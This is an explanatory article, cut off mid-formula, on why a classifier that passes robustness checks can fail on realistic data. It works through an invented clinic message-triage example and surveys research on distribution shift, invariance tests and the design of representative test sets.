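# Deciding whether to deploy a classifier that passes robustness checks but fails on realistic data

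## The conflict between the two kinds of test

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Developers test a classifier in several ways before release. In a robustness check, they deliberately alter test inputs, by adding noise, rewording them or mounting an attack, and see whether performance holds. In a realistic test, they run the classifier on a labelled sample that represents the deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs, with their true labels, that the classifier will receive in use. Some classifiers pass the robustness check but make many errors on the realistic test, and whoever is responsible for them then has to decide whether to release them.

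### The clinic

In an invented example, a developer has built a classifier that flags urgent messages sent by patients through a clinic's web portal, so that a nurse reads them first. The developer tested it on a lab set, a collection of test messages of which half were urgent. The classifier flagged 92% of the urgent messages, which is its detection rate (sensitivity in medical papers). It also flagged 5% of the non-urgent messages, which is its false-positive rate. Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate. The classifier gives each message a score and flags those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold would tend to raise both rates. The pair of rates at the threshold in use is the operating point.

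Next the developer reworded the lab messages, added typos and changed the names in them. The classifier's prediction changed for 3% of the messages, a share called the flip rate. This kind of robustness check is an invariance test, which measures only whether the prediction stays the same after a change that should not matter. It does not use the true labels, so a message counts as a success even if the classifier makes the same wrong prediction before and after the change.

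Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) covers four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the questions made no detectable difference to accuracy, yet 8–23% of the answers changed, because newly correct answers offset newly incorrect ones. Papers also differ in which changes they count. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), "prediction flip rate" means the chance that paraphrasing a question makes a correct answer incorrect, or the reverse. Its "mismatch rate", the share of questions whose original answer differs from the majority answer across paraphrases, is closer to the flip rate as defined here.

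Finally, the clinic sampled its real messages, and nurses labelled them. Only 2% were urgent. This share of truly positive inputs is called the base rate. On these messages, the classifier's detection rate was 70% and its false-positive rate was 10%.

Published lab sets resemble the invented one. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* tested ChatGPT on 150 made-up messages to kidney specialists, split evenly between non-urgent, urgent and emergent, and ChatGPT classified 93% correctly. In *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations*, 104 of the 178 test utterances were crises. Developers work this way partly because portal messages are protected health information. For that reason, the triage model in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) was trained and tested entirely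 on messages that a small language model had written. Even a benchmark with real messages can be tidier than an inbox. The test sets in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) kept pairs of cases in which the clinician's response made it clear which patient was more urgent.

Urgent messages are rare in real traffic. In *Students Need More Attention* (2020), cardiology clinicians marked 170 of 1,756 portal messages, about 10%, as needing an immediate phone call. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (2023), Swaminathan, López and colleagues counted crises in 0.55% of the 102,471 messages that patients sent in one month at a large tele-mental-health provider. The clinic's 2% is between these two rates.

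### A day of 10,000 messages

Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages a day. At a base rate of 2%, 200 are urgent and 9,800 are not. With a detection rate of 70%, the classifier catches 140 of the urgent messages and misses 60. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it raises 980 false alarms. The nurses therefore open 1,120 flagged messages, of which one in eight is urgent.

The clinic already uses a keyword rule, which flags any message containing a phrase such as "chest pain". This rule is the incumbent, the system that would stay in use if the classifier were not released. On the same real messages, the rule has a detection rate of 65% and a false-positive rate of 3%.

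| | Urgent messages caught (of 200) | Urgent messages missed | False alarms (of 9,800) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, rates from real messages (70%, 10%) | 140 | 60 | 980 | 12.5% |
| Classifier, rates from the lab set (92%, 5%) | 184 | 16 | 490 | 27.3% |
| Keyword rule (65%, 3%) | 130 | 70 | 294 | 30.7% |

The middle row is hypothetical. It shows what the clinic's day would have looked like if the classifier had kept its lab performance, which separates the effect of the base rate from the effect of worse performance. On the lab set, where half the messages were urgent, about 95% of flags were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but a base rate of 2%, that share falls to 27%. The worse rates then lower it to 12.5%, so the base rate accounts for most of the fall in this share. The rise in misses from 16 to 60 comes entirely from the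 lower detection rate. Half of the 980 false alarms would have occurred even at the lab rates.

A short formula gives all of these results. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Then

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d}{f}.$$

The first factor is 1 in the lab set and 1/49 at the clinic. The second factor is 18.4 for the classifier at its lab rates, 7 at its real rates, and 21.7 for the keyword rule. Because the rule has the highest second factor, its flags are right more often than the classifier's would be even at the lab rates, although the rule catches far fewer urgent messages.

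The same collapse appears with a real classifier's rates. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* reports a detection rate of 88.5% and a false-positive rate of 6.1% for a blood cancer. Nearly half the patients in the study had the disease, and 93% of positive results were correct. The paper projects that this share would fall to 43% at a base rate of 5% and 13% at 1%. Like the middle row of the table, these projections hold the detection and false-positive rates fixed, and results in a real outpatient department could be worse.

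Overall accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, hides most of this because the classifier's accuracy falls only from 93.5% on the lab set to 89.6% on real messages. On real messages, the keyword rule reaches 96.4%, and a program that never flagged anything would reach 98%.

Compared with the rule, the classifier catches ten more urgent messages a day and raises 686 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed urgent message does compared with a false alarm.

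### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the deployment distribution and the distribution of the data developers used to build or test a classifier. Below, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its true label, $p$ is the distribution in the lab and $q$ is the distribution at the clinic.

In label shift, the base rate changes but the distribution of messages within each class stays the same: $q(y) \neq p(y)$ but $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. The drop from half urgent to 2% urgent is a label shift if nothing else changed. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), label shift most often arises this way, when someone over-represents a rare class to balance the data. It can also happen after release, because disease prevalence changes with the seasons (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based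 Digital Health*, 2025). Label shift changes the probability that a given message is urgent. A vague message that is equally common among urgent and routine cases has a 50% chance of being urgent in the lab set and a 2% chance at the clinic.

Label shift cannot change the detection rate or the false-positive rate. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a two-line proof. The prediction $\hat{y}$ depends on the true label only through the input. If the inputs within each class have the same distribution in both places, the predictions within each class must too, so $q(\hat{y} \mid y) = p(\hat{y} \mid y)$. Medical writers often state the conclusion without the condition. For instance, *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians* (Rogers, McCall and colleagues, 2025) states that prevalence does not affect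 sensitivity and specificity. That is correct when only prevalence changes. At the clinic, the detection rate fell from 92% to 70% and the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 10%, so, sampling error aside, something other than the base rate must differ. Either the messages within each class are different, or the people who labelled the two sets judged urgency differently.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that does not change the correct label for any given input, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$ but $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. For example, the lab messages might be full sentences about one complaint each, while real patients type a few words on a phone, mention chest pain in the last line of a request to move an appointment, or write in Spanish. A nurse would still give the same text the same label in both settings. Messages in Spanish are one slice, meaning a recognisable part of the inputs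 such as one site, device, language or message type. A classifier can do well on most slices and badly on one.

The online textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but those differences would not have helped it diagnose real patients.

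In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. Suppose the lab set's labels treat "I have two days of insulin left" as routine, but the clinic has since decided that such messages need an answer within the hour. In medicine, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) traces concept shift to new diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines or outcome definitions. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. The usual formula, $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$, is not enough to identify concept shift, because label shift also changes $q(y \mid x)$, as the vague message showed. Concept shift differs from label shift in that the standard for urgency itself has changed.

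The clinic may have all three at once. A shift by itself is not enough reason to reject a classifier. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of these shifts do negligible harm to performance.

### Disagreement in real systems

The clinic's pattern is common enough that researchers have measured it, though mostly outside medicine. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions used photographs altered with blur, simulated fog or an adversarial attack, and others used unaltered photographs from new sources. For each model, they calculated how much its accuracy on the new photographs exceeded the level predicted from its accuracy on the standard test set. On a re-collected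 version of that test set, this surplus correlated only weakly with robustness to image corruptions (0.24) and hardly at all with robustness to adversarial attacks (−0.05). The models are old now, and some individual corruptions predicted the surplus better than the average across corruptions did.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reported a more favourable result for a different task, assigning every pixel of a street scene to a category. Mean performance under synthetic corruptions correlated strongly with mean performance under real ones. Two differences between the studies help reconcile this result with that of Taori and colleagues. Agnihotri and colleagues compared simulated bad weather with the real weather it imitates. They also correlated performance itself, and a model that is better overall will tend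 to score higher under both synthetic and real corruptions. Taori and colleagues had removed that effect.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much testing on familiar datasets can inflate a text classifier's measured performance. The classifier had to separate malicious prompts to a language model from harmless ones, with examples from 18 datasets. When training and test examples came from the same datasets, the AUC (the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one) was 0.996. When Fomin held out each whole dataset from training and tested on it, the pooled AUC was 0.912. Held-out benchmarks still differ from live traffic, so this test is only partly realistic.

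A classifier can also do worse on a lab set than in live use. The crisis-message detector that Swaminathan and colleagues built had a false-positive rate of 88% on its lab set, a third of which were crises, and 3% in live use. Its detection rate was about 98–99% in both. The developers had enriched the lab set with messages that patients sent in the week before a recorded crisis, and the non-crisis messages among these were unusually hard to tell from real crises. This explanation is consistent with the false-positive rates, but a supporting check fits it less well. When the team randomly discarded non-crisis live messages to match the lab base rate, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.82, the lab value. Random discarding changes only the base rate, which should hardly affect AUC. The live detection rate is also somewhat uncertain, because messages that neither the detector nor the staff had flagged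 were counted as non-crises.

Swaminathan and colleagues measured a keyword filter on the same live traffic, using a list of 275 words and phrases that was much broader than the clinic's rule. The filter caught 99.3% of crises with a false-positive rate of 9%, but fewer than 6% of the messages it flagged were crises.

### The choices open

The clinic can release the classifier as it is and retire the keyword rule. It can also restrict the release, for example by using the classifier only on the slices where it did well, or by running it alongside the rule and having nurses read every message that either one flags. Using both would catch between 140 and 200 urgent messages a day. The exact number depends on how many urgent messages both flag, which cannot be calculated from their separate rates.

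Another restriction is selective prediction, in which the classifier abstains on some inputs and passes them to a person or another system. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. At 80% coverage, the clinic's nurses would receive 2,000 of the day's 10,000 messages without a prediction.

To repair and retest the classifier, the clinic would change the training data, the threshold or the model and then run a new realistic test. It could gather data for this in a silent trial, running the classifier on live inputs without acting on its output. Meanwhile, the keyword rule would stay in place and keep missing 70 urgent messages a day, as it would if the clinic refused the classifier outright.

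## What passing a robustness check shows

The clinic's classifier had a flip rate of 3% in the lab but missed 30% of the urgent messages in real traffic. Both results can be true because the tests measure different things. Robustness checks also differ in what the tester alters, what the score counts and whether the test needs correct labels.

### What the main checks alter and score

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language classifiers that adapts ideas from software engineering. The tester lists abilities the task requires, such as handling typos, names or negation, and writes up to three types of test for each.

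A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. The tester usually generates them from a template, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and measures the share that the classifier gets wrong. In the clinic's test, the classifier should label "I have crushing chest pain" as urgent and "My chest pain is gone, please cancel my visit" as routine.

Another type is the invariance test, which the clinic's lab used. Ribeiro and colleagues scored it leniently, counting a changed prediction as a failure only if the predicted probability also moved by more than 0.1.

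In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change with a known effect and checks that the prediction does not move the wrong way. Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and counted a failure if the predicted sentiment became more positive by more than 0.1. At the clinic, adding "and now I can't breathe" to a message should never lower its urgency score.

Invariance and directional tests only compare two predictions, so a developer can run them on thousands of unlabelled messages. Neither checks whether an output is correct, as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) notes.

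Image classifiers have similar checks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two benchmarks built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-C contains photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated fog, at five levels of severity. Its score is an error rate, so it depends on the labels. ImageNet-P contains sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, and its score measures how often the prediction changes between neighbouring frames.

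The published ImageNet-P score, called the "mean flip rate", is easy to misread because it is relative to AlexNet, an older network. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) explains that the score divides a model's flip probability for each perturbation by AlexNet's, then averages the results. If AlexNet changed its prediction on 10% of frame pairs and a new model did so on 5%, the new model would score 50%, which is not a flip rate in the sense used for the clinic.

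Both benchmarks use changes chosen in advance. In an adversarial test, an attack algorithm searches for the change that does the most damage to each particular input. To keep the search meaningful, the tester limits the size of the change, usually with a mathematical norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm with a bound of $\varepsilon$, for example, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\Delta$ is the change, the robust error is

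$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\right],$$

the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong prediction. An attack that fails to find such a change does not prove that none exists. For some models, researchers can supply that proof, called a certificate.

| Check | What the tester alters | What the score counts | Labels needed? |
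|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality test | Nothing; the tester writes simple new examples | Wrong predictions | Yes |
| Invariance test | Details that should not matter | Changed predictions | No |
| Directional test | Something with a known effect | Predictions that move the wrong way | No, only the expected direction |
| Image corruptions (ImageNet-C) | Image quality, at five severities | Wrong predictions | Yes |
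| Image sequences (ImageNet-P) | Small steps from frame to frame | Changed predictions | No |
| Norm-bounded attack | Whatever does most damage within a size limit | Inputs that some permitted change makes wrong | Yes |

A classifier can do well on one robustness check and terribly on another. Ribeiro and colleagues tested Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier in late 2019. It failed in 5.6% of cases when they swapped two neighbouring characters in a tweet, but it failed every time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which it should have labelled positive or neutral. Ordinary benchmark accuracy can hide the same weakness. BERT, a research model, was 91.5% accurate on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed on 85% of simple sentences like the one about the plane.

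The Microsoft team had already tested its classifier extensively, but it still found many previously unknown bugs in a five-hour session with CheckList. That is a good reason to run such tests, but a failed test is more informative than a passed one. The commercial classifiers passed simple fairness tests with sentences such as "I am a black woman", and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the classifiers were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

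### What follows from a low flip rate

A low flip rate does support one firm conclusion. Write $x$ for an original message, $x'$ for its altered copy and $r$ for the flip rate, and suppose that the alteration never changes the correct label. If the classifier is right about $x$ and does not change its prediction, it is right about $x'$ too. The only originals whose success can be lost are the ones that flip, and those make up at most a share $r$ of the total. Therefore

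$$\text{accuracy on copies} \;\geq\; \text{accuracy on originals} - r.$$

On the clinic's lab set, accuracy was 93.5% and the flip rate was 3%, so accuracy on the altered copies was between 90.5% and 96.5%.

The guarantee is weaker for the detection rate, which the clinic cares more about. Half of the lab messages were urgent, so if every flip happened to an urgent message, 6% of the urgent messages flipped, and the detection rate on altered copies could be as low as 86%. In real traffic, where urgent messages are rare, the same flip rate would guarantee almost nothing about detection. A 3% flip rate allows 300 flips among 10,000 messages a day, and the classifier catches only 140 urgent messages, so all 140 could flip to "not urgent". Developers can avoid this problem by reporting the flip rate separately for urgent and non-urgent messages, although this requires labels.

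Two details of the test can also invalidate the bound. The lenient scoring that Ribeiro and colleagues used leaves out flips in which the probability moved only a little, so its failure rate can be lower than $r$ and cannot replace $r$ in the formula. The bound also assumes that the alterations preserve the correct label. If a share $s$ of them change it, the lower limit drops to accuracy minus $r$ minus $s$. For example, if nurses reviewed the reworded messages and found that 2% had changed in urgency, the clinic could be sure of only 88.5% accuracy on the altered copies.

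Even when the assumption holds, the bound covers only messages the developer could have produced by altering the lab messages in those particular ways. The classifier detected 70% of real messages, below the 86% that the bound guarantees for altered lab messages. Typos, new names and rewording did not reproduce this drop.

The developer could also reword real messages and might again find a flip rate of 3%. Accuracy on the reworded messages would then be within 3 percentage points of accuracy on the real ones, but the clinic would still need labels to measure that accuracy. A low flip rate shows only that the classifier performs about as well after the alteration as before, even if it performed badly before. A classifier that gives every message the same answer has a flip rate of zero under any alteration, and if that answer is "not urgent", it misses every urgent message.

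### Classifiers that are too steady

A classifier has excessive invariance when it ignores a change in the input that should change its prediction. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that training for robustness can cause this fault, and that a robustness certificate does not rule it out.

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits. One published model was certified as robust on 87% of the MNIST test images. For each of those images, the model was guaranteed to predict the correct digit even if the brightness of every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

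Tramèr and colleagues then tried to make people see a different digit by altering images within that limit. For each of 100 images, their program found the closest image of another digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled samples of the results, mixed with unaltered digits. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of those altered by hand.

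The certified model mostly kept the old label. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. It agreed with people on 60% of the automatically made images according to the paper's introduction, and 63% according to its results section.

The certificate was mathematically sound, and the model matched the original labels on 96% of the automatically made images. The mistake was to assume that a change within the limit could not alter the correct label. In the notation used for the clinic, the flip rate was low but $s$ was large.

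Tramèr and colleagues made the images specifically to change their labels, so these percentages don't estimate how often the model would fail in use. They also tested only the handwritten digits in MNIST, because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

Within that setting, however, training for robustness made the fault worse. On images altered by up to 0.3 that people saw as a new digit, an ordinary network matched people's labels 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist attacks of that size never did. In further experiments, training against larger attacks increased robustness to those attacks but reduced agreement with people's labels.

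A different way of measuring the size of a change would not easily solve this. The ideal measure would always place an input closer to others with the same label than to any with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues point out that anyone with such a measure could classify a new input perfectly by copying its nearest neighbour's label. Finding the measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

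An ordinary test set may not reveal excessive invariance either. The MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so they probably include few of the ambiguous shapes that would expose the fault. In such tidy data, a model can rely on features that predict the label and survive large perturbations but do not match what people look at. The clinic's lab set could have the same weakness if, say, its urgent messages were all short and its routine ones all long. A classifier that relied on length would score well, and typos and new names would hardly affect it.

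Excessive invariance also occurs in text. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. Changing a person's name in only one question should have made the pair non-duplicates, but the models failed on 35% and 30% of such pairs. Changing the name in both questions should have left the answer the same, and the models failed on only 12% and 9% of those pairs. An invariance test alone would have missed most of the problem.

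The clinic can test for this fault with small edits that change a message's urgency. "I have two days of insulin left" and "I have two months of insulin left" differ by one word, and a useful classifier should treat them differently. Directional tests and minimum functionality tests can both include such pairs.

### Robustness and accuracy on new data

The strongest evidence on whether robustness checks predict performance on unaltered new data comes from image classification. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found a weak relation there, but this result depends on how they defined robustness.

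Taori and colleagues begin with two imaginary models. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted test set, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. They would like to call the first more robust because it loses only 5 percentage points, while the second loses 14. But the second makes fewer errors on the shifted data, so it is the better one to deploy if that data represents the deployment distribution and all errors are equally serious.

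To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues used the surplus mentioned earlier, which they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Effective robustness is $\text{acc}_2 - \beta(\text{acc}_1)$, where $\text{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta(\text{acc}_1)$ is the shifted accuracy typical of models with that standard accuracy. The function $\beta$ was estimated from 78 ordinary models with no special robustness training. Suppose that ordinary models with a standard accuracy of 80% typically fall to 70%, and that those with 90% typically fall to 80%. A model that falls from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +5 points, and one that falls from 90% to 76% has −4, although the second is still more accurate on the shifted data.

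"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" uses two measures to evaluate training methods. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data above what its accuracy on standard data predicts. A training method can raise this surplus while making a model worse, so the paper also measures relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on shifted data when developers apply the method to a given model. A useful method should improve both measures.

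On four datasets of new photographs, a model's accuracy on the standard test set closely predicted its accuracy on the new images, with $r^2$ between 0.83 and 1.00. Most models trained for robustness did no better than this trend. The main exceptions had trained on far more data, and the more accurate of these beat the trend by only about 1 to 2 points. One model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data did not beat it at all.

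These results describe the image models of 2020. By 2023, models trained on captioned images from the web, such as CLIP, appeared to have broken the pattern, as studies had reported large gains in their effective robustness. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found that most of the reported gain came from the choice of standard test set.

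Those studies had used ImageNet as the standard test for every model, including models that had never trained on it. A model trained on other data tends to do relatively badly on ImageNet, so the trend predicts low accuracy for it on the shifted data, and its actual accuracy is higher. Shi and colleagues instead used a test set drawn from YFCC, a collection of captioned web images, and the models trained on ImageNet then looked more robust.

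To remove this effect, they predicted shifted accuracy from accuracy on two standard tests, one for each source of training data. Models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, had an average surplus of 5.96 points when ImageNet was the only standard test and 0.00 when both tests were used. For models trained on YFCC, the average surplus fell from 2.59 points to 0.77.

Broader training can still be useful to someone choosing a model. Shi and colleagues accept that models trained on very large collections can be highly accurate on shifted images, but they argue that accuracy on the training sources already predicts most of that performance. A clinic would benefit from a more accurate classifier whatever the explanation. Shi and colleagues' method requires knowing what data each model was trained on, so a buyer cannot apply it to a commercial model whose training data is secret.

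Robustness and accuracy are also closely linked in language models. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine openly available models 100 examples from each of six benchmarks. They presented each example in 24 ways, using paraphrases, different demonstrations, random settings and added noise. A model counted as consistent on an example only if all 24 answers agreed. Across models and benchmarks, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

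If that pattern holds for the clinic's classifier, a low flip rate on the lab messages is roughly what we would expect from its high lab accuracy, so the invariance test adds less evidence than it seems to. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also suggest that very high accuracy on a task is a sign that a model is ready for deployment. But they measured consistency on benchmark examples, which may not resemble the inputs a deployed classifier receives. The pattern also had exceptions. On one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, two models from the same family differed by 1 point in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78% of the examples and the other on 56%.

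### When robustness checks are good evidence

The weak relation that Taori and colleagues found is an average over many kinds of alteration and models. Robustness checks can be more informative when the alterations resemble the variation in the data the classifier will receive.

Neighbouring video frames look almost the same to a person, yet a classifier may label them differently. Taori and colleagues scored models on the worst prediction among frames close to a chosen one. Models trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another, so resistance to small artificial changes carried over to small natural ones. But for one widely used network design, the relative robustness of such models averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. They lost less accuracy between the chosen frame and the worst one, but they started with lower accuracy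 and still ended below the ordinary models.

Robustness training had a clearer benefit on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on this set. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, meaning it was that much more accurate on these images than it would have been without that training.

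A better choice of alterations can help too. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 image corruptions into six categories, grouping corruptions together if training on one tended to protect a model against the others. They measured how far the accuracy of 21 models fell under each corruption. The falls had an average correlation of 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories. A model that stays accurate under several kinds of noise may therefore still fail when the colours change.

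The researchers next tested how well different sets of corruptions predicted accuracy losses on five datasets of natural images. Sets of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they covered two categories and 0.72 when they covered all six categories. The best sets were large, covered every category and gave each category equal weight. Their average correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for Hendrycks and Dietterich's two benchmarks.

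The older benchmarks still predicted the losses better than the new sets did on ImageNetV2, the re-collected version of the standard test set. All of these correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues reported for ImageNetV2. One likely reason is that Laugros and colleagues, like Agnihotri and colleagues, did not remove the effect of overall accuracy. They state that their models had similar standard accuracies, which should limit this effect, but the models ranged from a small network to a much larger one trained on extra data.

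The clinic's robustness check should include a wider range of alterations. Typos, changed names and rewording leave the content and structure of a message intact. The developer could also cut messages down to a few words, bury the urgent complaint in a request about an appointment, or translate messages into Spanish. These alterations are closer to how real patients' messages differ, but they are still guesses about the deployment distribution, and the developer can only check them against real messages.

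Robustness checks are easiest to justify when an attacker chooses the inputs. Someone who sends spam, or the kind of malicious prompt Fomin's classifier was meant to detect, can keep rewording it until it gets through. Inputs designed to evade the classifier are then part of the deployment distribution, so a realistic test has to include them.

A flip rate from an ordinary invariance test can badly understate this risk, because it measures the effect of a single alteration and an attacker can try many. If each rewording had an independent 3% chance of changing the prediction, at least one would succeed 46% of the time in 20 attempts and 78% of the time in 50. Real attempts are not independent, since some inputs lie close to the threshold and others far from it. In the experiment by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, models were consistent across all 24 versions much more often than independence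 would predict (on film reviews, for 81–94% of examples rather than 33–54%). The calculation therefore probably overstates the success of random rewording. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt could do better than random.

Norm-bounded attacks are also a poor model of many real attackers. A spammer can change a message by any amount, as long as it still serves its purpose. A useful attack test would give people or programs a realistic number of attempts to evade the classifier, and reviewers would then check that each successful message was still spam. Ribeiro and colleagues say that CheckList is not directly suitable for worst-case security problems, so passing its invariance tests would not show that a classifier can withstand these attackers.

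Few patients at the clinic have a reason to hide an urgent message from the nurses, but some may learn that writing "chest pain" brings a faster reply and add it to routine requests. This would cause more false alarms. The developer could estimate the effect by adding the phrase to real routine messages and counting how many the classifier then flags.

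## Building a test that represents real inputs

Even a realistic test can mislead if the tester draws the sample from the wrong place, labels it carelessly or makes it too small.

### Planning the test

The tester first writes down the claim the test should support, including the users, sites, devices and period it covers. At the clinic, the claim might be: "On messages that adult patients send through this clinic's portal, by phone or computer, from January to June, the classifier detects more urgent messages than the keyword rule and raises at most 500 false alarms a day." A good result would not support the same claim about children, another clinic or the following winter.

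Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such conditions belong in the claim itself, because performance depends on them. They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. In their main example, companies testing automated cars in California reported their mileage and how often the system disengaged. Each company chose its own vehicles and routes, so a low disengagement rate could mean a better system or easier roads.

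The clinic should then draw messages at random from the portal's full record of incoming messages, before any rule or person has sorted them. The sample should cover nights and weekends as well as office hours. Records the clinic keeps for other purposes are easier to get but can be badly incomplete. A complaints file, for example, contains only the missed messages that somebody noticed.

If the developer also uses clinic messages for training or for setting the threshold, the tester has to set some aside for the test. A random split usually makes the test too easy, because messages from the same patient can end up in both halves, as can quirks of the data, such as a standard footer that appears mostly in urgent threads. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that a model can do well on such a split without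 having the competence that people attribute to it. The tester should instead hold out whole groups that match the claim, such as patients whose messages the developer never used for a claim about new patients, or entire clinics or devices for a claim about new ones. The test messages should also be later than the training messages, because the classifier will be used on future messages.

Nurses then label the sample without seeing the classifier's score or the keyword rule's flag, since either could sway a close decision. They use a written definition of urgency that matches the clinic's current policy, and they see flagged and unflagged messages mixed in random order. Two nurses can label each message independently, with a third settling disagreements. Some errors will remain, so the tester should report how often the first two nurses agreed.

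The tester fixes the threshold, the metrics, the slices to report and the pass marks before anyone compares the predictions with the labels. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends publishing such choices in advance, as researchers do for drug trials, so that nobody can redefine success after seeing the result. The same reasoning limits how often a developer can use a test set. If the developer adjusts the classifier after a poor result and retests it on the same messages, a better score may only mean that the classifier now fits those messages.

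### How many messages to label

Suppose the nurses label 2,000 random messages. At a base rate of 2%, about 40 will be urgent. If the classifier catches 28 of them, its observed detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 83%. This interval comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which Kaur also uses. The method's 95% intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. The classifier could therefore be much worse or much better than the keyword rule, which detects 65%.

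The false-positive rate is far more precise because it comes from the other 1,960 messages. If the classifier flags 196 of them, the interval is about 9% to 11%. The total number of labelled messages therefore says little about how well a test measures detection. The number of urgent ones matters much more. Write $n$ for the number of messages labelled, $\pi$ for the base rate and $d$ for the detection rate. The interval extends about

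$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{\pi n}}$$

on either side of the estimate, so cutting its width to a third takes about nine times as many labels.

If the test has 400 urgent messages and the classifier catches 280 of them, the interval narrows to about 65% to 74%. To find 400 by random sampling, the nurses would have to label about 20,000 messages, or two full days of traffic. At 30 seconds per message, that would take almost 170 hours.

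Even 400 urgent messages may not be enough to compare the classifier with the keyword rule. Both systems receive the same messages, so the difference between their detection rates depends only on the urgent messages that exactly one of them catches. If the classifier alone catches 60 of the 400 and the rule alone catches 40, the classifier is 5 percentage points ahead, with an interval of about 0 to 10 points. If they disagree more often, with 140 caught only by the classifier and 120 only by the rule, the lead is still 5 points but the interval widens to about −3 to 13.

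These calculations assume that each message is an independent piece of evidence. Messages from one patient often share the same illness, vocabulary and language, so a classifier that misses one is more likely to miss the next. Kaur applies a standard correction to red-team benchmarks (collections of harmful requests that test whether a language model refuses them), because their prompts often come in families of paraphrases. If each cluster contains $m$ cases and the correlation within clusters is $\rho$, then $n$ cases are worth about

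$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

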